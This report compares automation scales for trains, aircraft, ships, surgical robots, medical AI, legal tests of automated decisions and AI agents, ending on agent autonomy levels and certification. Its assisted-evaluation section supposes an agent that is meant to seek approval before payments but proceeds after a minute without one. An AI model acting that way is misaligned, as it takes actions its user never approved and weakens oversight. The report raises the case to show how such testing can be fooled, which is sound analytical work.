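Urban railways use grades of automation from 0 to 4, which the international standard IEC 62290-1 defines by the jobs left for staff on the train.

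At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight. At grade 1 a driver still accelerates and brakes, but equipment stops the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the front cab watches the track, handles the doors and gives the command to leave. London's Victoria line has worked roughly this way since it opened in 1968. Grade 3 has no driver at the front, but an attendant on board handles doors and emergencies, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board, as on Copenhagen's metro.

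None of the grades of train automation is called "high". High automation could reasonably start at grade 3, because from that grade up nobody on the train has to watch the track ahead. A rater who cares more about emergencies might choose grade 4, where there may be no staff on board when something goes wrong.

The fallback is the driver at grade 2, the attendant at grade 3, and the control system and control-room staff at grade 4. "Unattended" therefore means that the train has no staff on board, though staff still oversee the railway. They may take several minutes to reach a train stopped in a tunnel. A railway can plan for this delay because a train stopped on a closed track and protected by signals is usually in little danger. A car stopped on a motorway does not have that protection.

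A system's level of automation depends on the scale used. An airport rail shuttle with no staff on board is at the top of the rail scale, but SAE would put a similar shuttle at Level 4, one below the top, because it cannot leave its enclosed course. The rail scale has no equivalent of SAE's Level 5 and doesn't need one, since no train can leave its track.

### Aircraft: how much authority the person keeps

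The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale for AI in aviation that combines the stages of a task with the authority of the person using the system. The table summarises the version in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). EASA followed this guidance with a formal rulemaking proposal in November 2025.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority |
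|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the person involved only after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA calls Level 3 "advanced automation", its nearest equivalent to "high". Up to Level 2B, the pilot or air traffic controller is the fallback. Level 3A resembles SAE's Level 3 because a person can stop supervising but has to respond to an alert. At Level 3B, the system has to handle problems without human help.

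The most important change may come earlier, between 2A and 2B. The person still directs what happens at 2A, but at 2B the AI can choose an action and carry it out while the person supervises. This is roughly the point on Sheridan and Verplank's list where the person goes from approving actions to vetoing them. A rater who used level 6 on that list as the threshold for high automation would rate 2B as high. EASA puts both sublevels under "human-AI teaming", a phrase that Shneiderman would presumably reject, so anyone quoting an EASA level should include the letter.

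The scale covers only AI-based systems, which could mislead someone comparing aircraft. A conventional autopilot has no EASA AI level, even though it may hold an aircraft's height and heading for hours, while a new AI tool that only highlights runways on a screen does have one. A system with a level falls under EASA's AI guidance, but it doesn't necessarily do more of the flying than a system without one.

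### Ships: from four degrees to separate functions

The International Maritime Organization, IMO, is the United Nations agency for shipping. In 2018, when it began checking whether its existing rules could cover autonomous ships, it described four degrees of autonomy:

- **Degree one:** the ship automates some processes, and seafarers on board operate it and stand ready to take control.
- **Degree two:** people operate the ship from another location, with seafarers on board.
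- **Degree three:** people operate the ship from another location, with nobody on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The middle degrees measure where the people are. If an officer moves from the bridge to an office on shore and steers by joystick, the ship goes from degree one to degree three, but the machine has taken over none of the steering. The remotely steered ship might be less automated than a degree one ship with a good autopilot. IMO cautioned that the degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at several of them during one voyage.

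In May 2026 IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for these ships. It applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

IMO's new *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) describes each function of a ship, such as navigation or anchoring, as autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. This separates how a function is operated from whether people are on board, which the earlier degrees had mixed. For example, a ship can navigate autonomously while a crew on board looks after the cargo and engines.

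The code defines "autonomous" equipment as equipment "designed and verified" to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A shipowner who follows the code has to satisfy the national authority through design review, testing and regular surveys. The rules for cars differ in that a carmaker assigns an SAE level that no test can conclusively confirm.

The definition is less clear about how much a machine has to do. IMO defines a control action as gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action, the four stages proposed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Because the definition joins them with "or", a system that only analyses radar signals without help could count as autonomous on a literal reading. IMO probably did not intend this. According to the preamble, enhanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the code,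 and the technology has to augment or replace functions that the crew would otherwise perform, though "augment" is still a broad term.

In practice the threshold depends on the national authority, because the code applies when that authority considers compliance with the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. This is a sensible way to avoid paperwork for every new autopilot, but two countries could treat the same ship differently.

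### Fallback at sea

A ship in trouble often cannot stop safely, because it may drift into other traffic or onto rocks. Under the code, the designers should therefore define one or more fallback states in advance and assess their risks. The ship enters one when it can no longer stay within its "operational envelope", the description of what the whole ship can safely do. Individual systems have their own operating conditions. If fog blocks the cameras' view but the radar is enough for safe navigation, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on.

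The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when on shore, and the code requires human oversight of autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft of the code that this requirement seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts whether a function could be completely autonomous with that oversight.

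The contradiction is milder if oversight only means the power to override, which the code defines as taking over a function under autonomous or remote operation. Friedman's objection is much stronger if oversight means constant watching, because the ship would then always need a person involved, and "autonomous" would mean little more than SAE's Level 2.

Delegations to IMO do not seem to have agreed on how close human oversight should be. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records a view that effective human oversight must continue in every mode of operation. It also records one state's call to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy". The code's definitions contain no levels, so a law imposing such liability would first have to define "higher".

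The code offers a useful substitute for a level. Each ship's safety certificate should come with a record that includes a summary of how tasks are allocated, and the operational envelope has to describe how work is divided between people and systems. The authority may review its approval if circumstances change, such as when a control centre approved to operate one ship takes on a second. The first ship's equipment would be the same, but the operators would have less attention to give that ship.

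### Surgery: "high" with a doctor watching

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. The table gives them for surgery.

| Level | Name | What the robot does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Performs the operation |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or steadies the surgeon's movements | Keeps continuous control |
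| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and oversees it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Plans a task, then performs it | Selects or approves the plan |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | No part |

On this scale, the robot takes over more of the physical work up to Level 2 and more of the decisions from Level 3. Shneiderman and Taylor seem to put the da Vinci robot in different quadrants, but on this scale it is clearly at Level 0 when it only follows the surgeon's hand movements.

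A surgical robot at Level 4, "high autonomy", still works under a doctor's supervision. Yang and colleagues compare it to a surgeon in training who is supervised by a senior colleague. The doctor is therefore the fallback, whereas at SAE's Level 4 the fallback is the machine. The nearest surgical equivalent to SAE's Level 4 is Level 5. A hospital manager who knew only the car levels could dangerously assume that a Level 4 surgical robot needed nobody in the room.

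Supervision also means something different in an operating theatre. A surgeon who takes over from a robot has to know what it has already cut and what it was about to do. There may also be no equivalent of pulling a car onto the hard shoulder, because stopping halfway through an operation can itself harm the patient.

Robots on the market are far from this point. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared from 2015 to 2023. On their adapted version of the scale, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5.

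Lee and colleagues' scale starts at Level 1 and has no separate level for robots that Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0, so the 42 is not evidence that most surgical robots have some autonomy. The counts are more reliable at the top of the scale. The review included no highly autonomous surgical robots if "high" means Level 4, and seven if it means any robot that performs a task by itself.

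### Diagnosis: who interprets the result

The American Medical Association, AMA, classifies medical AI in an appendix to the codes that US doctors use for billing. Its classes follow the software's contribution to a doctor's work:

- **Assistive** software detects something relevant, such as a possible lump on a scan, without analysing it.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or measures what it finds, for example by estimating the size of the lump or the risk of cancer. A doctor still interprets the result.
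- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a medical conclusion without a doctor taking part at the time.

The AMA divides its top class, "autonomous", into three levels, and software in this class does not necessarily treat patients. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or a choice of treatments, and a doctor has to act before anything happens. At level II, it starts the process but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, it starts the process and a doctor has to take the initiative to object.

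Level I requires approval before the software acts, so it is close to level 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Levels II and III let the software act unless someone vetoes it, so they belong at 6 or above. Level I software can therefore count as "autonomous" for billing and still fall below the threshold for high automation of treatment.

Some software, for example, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, so a clinic without an eye specialist can take the photographs and get a result that no doctor has checked. A patient with a positive result goes to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test. The word "autonomous" does not show that this human fallback covers only false alarms.

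### One screening programme, two divisions of work

Automation can also differ between patients in the same clinic on the same day. A Swedish randomised trial compared two ways of reading mammograms from about 106,000 women. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other arm, AI software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

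The software set how many radiologists would read each examination, and nobody had to approve its choices, so that task was highly automated. Deciding whether to call a woman back for more tests was not highly automated, because radiologists made that decision for everyone. For women with low scores, the software in effect replaced one of the two readers. Women with the highest scores still had both readers, who also had the software's help.

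If one examination in ten scored 10, 100 examinations would need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. This is close to the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial's researchers reported in their interim results. An average of 1.1 readings per examination would hide the fact that some examinations were read once and others twice. The AMA classes would not show this difference either, because the software did the same analysis on every image and a radiologist always interpreted it.

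Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The results are good evidence for this division of work, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. They cannot show that the software could safely read the low-risk examinations alone, because it never did so in the trial. A hospital citing the trial in support of "AI screening" would need to say which women still had two readers, which had one, and who set the cut-off.

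### The labels side by side

The table compares one system from each field. The last column uses level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list as the threshold, the lowest level at which a system acts without waiting for approval. The surgical robot is hypothetical because no robot in Lee and colleagues' review reached Level 4.

| System | Fallback | Operating conditions | Label in its own field | Acts without approval? |
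|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The driving system, which has to stop the car safely | One part of a city, in suitable weather | Level 4, "High Driving Automation" | Yes |
| Metro train with no staff on board | The control system and control-room staff | Closed track | Grade 4, unattended | Yes |
| Cockpit AI that suggests a diversion airport | The pilots | The flights it was designed to support | Level 1B | No |
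| Cargo ship that navigates itself, with staff on shore | A predefined fallback state, with the master responsible | The ship's operational envelope, such as its route and maximum wave height | "Autonomous", with no level | Yes |
| Surgical robot that makes medical decisions | The supervising doctor | The operations it was designed for | Level 4, "high autonomy" | Yes, though the doctor can step in |
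| Retinal screening software | An eye specialist, but only for patients it refers | People with diabetes, using a suitable camera | "Autonomous" | Yes for the result, no for treatment |

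## Apply the legal tests for an automated decision

Engineers can rate a system's automation on a scale, but laws often need a yes-or-no test, because a rejected job applicant either has a right to challenge the decision or does not. Under data protection laws in Europe and California, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision. This can be hard to judge because people take part to different degrees.

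### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

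A decision that meets this test is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review", for a decision to fall outside Article 22. An employer therefore can't avoid the article by having someone click "confirm" on every rejection, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

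The legal boundary therefore doesn't match any level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list. A system that waits for approval is at level 5 whether or not the person approving has read the file, but the decision falls outside Article 22's restriction only if the approval is careful rather than token. Even a level 4 system, which only makes suggestions, can produce solely automated decisions if its users accept every suggestion without thinking.

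A recent fine against Uber is an example of a clear breach. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and the drivers lost their income from Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for these decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. Nobody assessed the cases before the software acted, according to the authority, so it did not have to decide how much review is enough.

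### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. Under this ruling, SCHUFA could not avoid the test by saying that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided to refuse the loan.

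The court had evidence that the bank relied heavily on the score, because a low one led it to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its scoring and, as the law firm TLT points out, the bank would not have had the information to explain it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

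The judgment changes which task a compliance officer has to rate. SCHUFA's software only analyses information, the second of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages, and leaves the choice to the bank. That analysis becomes a decision when the bank relies on it heavily, so two identical scores could have different legal status if one lender relies heavily on the score and another barely looks at it.

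The court gave no figure for "draws strongly", and a legal commentary published by Mondaq treats its meaning as an open question. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers is probably drawing strongly on the score, while one that refuses 60 after reading everyone's bank statements probably isn't. A lender that refuses 85 could not tell from the judgment alone whether it draws strongly on the score.

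### The unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have relaxed the contract exception, so an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

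An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had no position yet, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects one in February. The two institutions then have to negotiate a final text. Until that text takes effect, employers have to comply with the existing Article 22.

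### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now generally let software reject applicants, as long as it tells them about the automated decision and lets them challenge the result and reach a person. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

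The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

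Under the draft, designing the system or typing in the data also does not count as human involvement in its decisions. Spot checks are not enough either, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If a manager checks 50 of 1,000 rejections, the other 950 are still solely automated.

The ICO treats some automatic results as human decisions. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the machine applies it. By the same reasoning, a delivery firm that automatically rejects applicants without a driving licence might fall outside the rules. The rules would still cover a firm that rejects everyone who scores below 60, because a person chose the cut-off but the software evaluated the applicants. A form that adds two points for each year of experience is harder to classify, since a person set the whole formula but the result still ranks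 people.

The formula could still make automated decisions even though it is simple. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) states that a system does not have to use AI or complex algorithms to do so. This supports leaving technical sophistication out of a measure of automation.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the ICO's report *Recruitment rewired* found that most employers thought their automated hiring tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making them. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns that having a manager review a shortlist is often not enough. Such a review may give shortlisted applicants a human decision, but not the applicants the software has already removed.

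The statutory definition is already law, but the ICO's criteria may still change. The ICO published them in draft for consultation in March 2026, and the contents page of its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### California's "substantially replace"

California's privacy rules cover technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". From 1 January 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have new duties, including giving notice beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting people opt out.

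"Substantially" suggests a matter of degree, perhaps a machine that does 80% of the work. But the rules define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. For a person's involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output along with other relevant information; and
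- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A reviewer must meet all three conditions to count. A senior manager who can overrule the software but does not understand its scores fails the first, and a well-trained assistant who has to follow the scores fails the third. The second is the hardest to judge because the rules set no minimum time for analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, according to Debevoise's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025). That draft could have covered a program that ranks applicants for a careful recruiter, but the final rules do not cover it. The CPPA, the state's privacy agency, also removed references to artificial intelligence but said the rules still cover AI because they apply to any technology that meets the definition.

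### Canada ties human involvement to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal government departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. The level depends largely on how serious and reversible the effects are, but a system that replaces a human decision scores more points than one that only assists with one.

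The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. This is clearer for departments than Article 22, but they still have to work out whether a person who accepts a recommendation in seconds has made the decision.

The impact level can also depend on the department's precautions. A raw score of 51% to 75% of the maximum puts a system at level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the assessment takes 15% off the raw score. A system with a raw score of 55% then drops to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The rule rewards good precautions, but it can let a department with a borderline system substitute measures such as testing and consultation for a person's judgement.

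### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it has no scale for those levels. According to its preamble, such systems have some independence from human involvement. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude only systems designed to work entirely under manual human control. Software that produces a recommendation by itself after a person enters data has enough autonomy to qualify.

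This sets the threshold very low. Software that only suggests options, around level 2 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, could meet this part of the definition. The system must also infer how to produce its output, and the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A traditional lift would therefore fall outside the Act however much work it does. So the Act uses something close to Alfredo and colleagues' criterion of technical sophistication to decide what counts as AI, but not to decide how automated a system is.

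Most of the Act's heavier duties depend on what people use the system for. The Act lists evaluating job applicants as a high-risk use even if a recruiter makes every decision, but it doesn't list choosing the next song, which software can do all day without anyone's help. This makes sense because a biased ranking can harm applicants through the recruiter who relies on it. If the duties applied only above a certain level of automation, developers would also be tempted to add an approval button to avoid them.

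The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Human oversight of a high-risk system must suit its risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must know that they may rely on it too much.

Employers need to check when these duties begin. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the uses on its list. According to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to new fixed dates in May 2026, and Parliament adopted its position in June. This amendment to the Act is separate from the unfinished amendment to the GDPR.

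### Weapons

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator supervises and can override is still autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". The directive excludes mines, although they also need no operator to detonate.

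Governments have not agreed on an international equivalent. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules.

### One hiring score under each test

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A supplier's machine-learning software scores each one and recommends rejecting 800 applicants and interviewing 200. A recruiter then opens every file, spends an average of 20 seconds on each, and changes 20 of the recommendations (2%). Applicants hear nothing until the recruiter has finished.

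On these facts alone, the likely classifications are as follows.

| Test | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated | Evidence that the recruiter weighs each application |
| SCHUFA judgment | The supplier's score is probably a decision in its own right | Evidence that the employer does not rely heavily on the score |
| UK GDPR | Solely automated, but generally allowed with safeguards | The recruiter's training, authority and records |
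| California, from January 2027 | Covered | Proof that the recruiter meets all three conditions |
| Canada, if the employer were a federal department | Covered | Nothing about the recruiter, though the impact level decides whether a person must make the final decision |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | Nothing about the recruiter |

The first four classifications are open to dispute because no law in the table sets a minimum review time or a minimum rate of overturned results. Twenty seconds is enough to check whether someone has a driving licence, but hardly enough to weigh a two-page CV against a score. If a proper reading takes three minutes, 1,000 files need 50 hours, and the recruiter spent about five and a half.

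The average could also combine quick and careful reviews. If the recruiter spent 5 seconds on each of 900 files and 155 seconds on each of the other 100, the average would still be 20 seconds. The recruiter may have made the decisions about those 100 applicants, but almost certainly not about the 900. The ICO's draft criteria apply to each decision, so the employer could not use the careful reviews to justify the quick ones.

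The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because good scoring software might deserve to be overruled only 2% of the time. The employer could test this by having recruiters judge the same files without seeing the scores. If they disagreed with the software on about 20 files, the low rate would be consistent with real review, but if they disagreed on 150, the recruiter who saw the scores was probably deferring to them.

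It also matters which 20 results the recruiter changed. If all 20 were people the software had recommended for interview, every applicant it marked for rejection was rejected. If 16 of the changes reversed a recommended rejection, 784 of the 800 low scorers (98%) were still rejected. Either result resembles the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA.

European law does not settle the case in which the recruiter reviews every file carefully and still agrees with the software 98% of the time. "Draws strongly" implies reliance, so independent agreement should probably not meet the test. But the court inferred reliance largely from how often a low score led to refusal, so an employer with the same pattern would need good records to show that its recruiter reached those conclusions independently.

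The employer could give the recruiter more time, show the application before the score, and ask for a short reason for each decision. It could instead accept that the decisions are automated and comply with the rules for automated decisions. This is fairly practical in the UK, where safeguards are usually enough. In the EU the employer would need an exception, such as the one for decisions necessary for a contract. The 2017 guidelines suggest that automated shortlisting may qualify when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. With 1,000 applications and 50 hours of reading, that argument would be difficult to win.

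## Rate AI agents and the automation of AI research

The hiring software in that example only scores applications, so a lawyer knows which decisions to examine. A general-purpose AI agent is harder to rate because one model does many jobs. In one morning it might look up a train time, rebuild a spreadsheet and send forty emails, and its user might play a different role in each task.

Users can also change how they divide the work with an agent. SAE's levels for cars work partly because the manufacturer fixes what each driving feature does. In Claude Code, the user can switch from approving every action to approving none while the model, tools and job stay the same, and Anthropic's usage data show that many experienced users do. An agent's level therefore has to be stated with the task and the permission settings, and it no longer applies when the user changes either.

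### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent by the role its user plays. They describe one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy and keep everything else about it constant. Its model can operate a computer through the screen, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

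| Level | User's role | Who does what on the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
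| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. It stops only for such things as a password or confirmation of the report's format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read a log and switch the agent off, but cannot steer it. |

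Levels 3 and 4 are the easiest to confuse because the agent does nearly all the work at both. They differ in what the agent asks the user. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the document, while a Level 4 agent chooses a casual style with bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

The name "approver" can mislead anyone who knows Sheridan and Verplank's list. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 agent needs approval for only a few of its actions, so for most steps it belongs at level 6 or above on that list, not at level 5. Even their Level 2 agent reads and summarises reports by itself, so the reading is highly automated although the report as a whole is not.

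If a user approves every request without reading it, an agent designed for Level 4 operates close to Level 5. Feng and colleagues ask how designers could stop Level 4 users from approving requests carelessly, but leave the question open.

A Level 5 agent needs no help from the user and gives the user no way to offer any, but these two properties don't have to go together. Suppose a coding agent works all night without asking a question, but lets the user pause it and change the plan at any moment. It needs as little from the user as a Level 5 agent and leaves the user at least as much control as a Level 3 agent does, so it doesn't fit any level of the scale. In this respect, Feng and colleagues reintroduce part of the trade-off between automation and human control that Shneiderman criticised. A rater can avoid the problem by recording separately how often the agent needs the user and what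 the user can change.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. Some earlier scales instead reserve the higher levels for more capable systems.

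They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but processes thousands of sums unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent might have a web browser, a terminal and a company's email account but keep asking its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. The second agent could do far more damage with a single mistake, but a company that restricts only highly autonomous agents would restrict the first and not the second.

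In this definition, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. In Feng and colleagues' example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the chatbot checked every step, the medical agent would count as Level 1 or 2 even though no person took part. Anyone using the scale to judge human control therefore has to trace the chain of requests back to a person.

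### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's autonomy. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The later text of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names the UK AI Security Institute and METR as possible certifiers.

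Certificates could help developers who combine agents from different companies. If every agent in a group is at Level 1, they all wait for someone to assign them work. A group of only Level 5 agents may communicate so little that people find it hard to steer or audit. Testers could also use certificates to choose what to examine, such as long-term planning in a Level 5 agent or how a Level 3 agent decides when to consult its user.

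The main difficulty is that a certificate would expire quickly. Feng and colleagues accept that a new tool or environment can invalidate it, and propose a faster renewal for minor updates. But users now add tools themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 20 support a common standard for connecting outside tools. If a user connects an agent to a payment system, nobody has tested that combination. A certifier could approve only a fixed list of tools, which would work for a bank's internal agent but would remove much of the appeal of a general-purpose one.

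It is also unclear who should apply for a certificate. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, neither company can see or fully control the other's contribution. The platform's owner doesn't know what the business will use the agent for, and the business can't inspect the model. A certificate held by either company would cover only part of what determines the agent's level of automation.

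### Assisted evaluation

Certifiers would need a test of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues think ordinary capability tests are unsuitable because they measure only whether an agent completes a task. Reading the agent's code, as Cihon and colleagues proposed, is cheap but leaves out how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help:

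1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
3. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help that belongs to Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and records it.
4. If the agent still falls short, the user adds consultation, which belongs to Level 3, and then continues down the scale.
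5. When the agent reaches T, the tester uses the record of help to assign the level.

A full test can take five rounds. To save money, the tester may start at the level they expect and then give less help if the agent passes or more if it fails.

Suppose an agent completes 62% of one kind of task alone, 78% with approvals and 91% with consultation. Its level of automation then depends on what success rate counts as a pass.

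| Pass mark | Least help that reaches it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None (62%) | 5 |
| 75% | Approvals (78%) | 4 |
| 90% | Consultation (91%) | 3 |

Feng and colleagues leave T to the tester, which is reasonable because the right value depends on the loss from a failure. Rearranging the break-even formula for automation failures gives a minimum success rate of L / (g + L), where g is the gain from a success and L is the loss from a failure. If a success saves one hour, the minimum is 60% when a failure wastes an hour and a half, 75% when it wastes three hours and 90% when it wastes nine. The same agent could fairly be rated Level 5 for drafting internal notes and Level 3 for preparing a tax return. This calculation ignores the time the user spends helping, which would raise the minimum for levels with more user involvement.

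A deeper problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs to reach a standard, which is much closer to capability than to a design decision. With a pass mark of 75%, an agent would move from Level 4 to Level 5 if a new model raised its score without help from 62% to 76%, even if the developer changed none of its permissions. An easier set of tasks would have the same effect.

The result can also depend on what the agent does when nobody answers. For example, a developer might build an agent to ask for approval before every payment. In the first round, with no user, it might wait forever and fail, so the test would correctly put it below Level 5. If it instead carries on after a minute without an answer, it might pass and be rated Level 5.

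A tester could keep the useful part of this method by reporting both the level the developer designed the agent for and the level at which it reaches the pass mark. An agent designed for Level 5 that needs to consult its user to pass is getting too little supervision. An agent designed for Level 3 that passes without help may be interrupting its user unnecessarily, unless the user wants a say for other reasons.

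### How the AI Agent Index rated real products

In the AI Agent Index, researchers at several universities survey prominent agents. The 2025 edition applies Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 products publicly available on 31 December 2025. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent.

| Kind of product | Number | Levels for the group | Levels in a case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 | ChatGPT Agent: 2–4 |
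| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity Comet: 4–5 |
| Business platforms, while someone designs an agent | 13 | 1–2 | HubSpot Breeze: 1–3 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | 13 | 3–5 | HubSpot Breeze: 5, when events trigger it |

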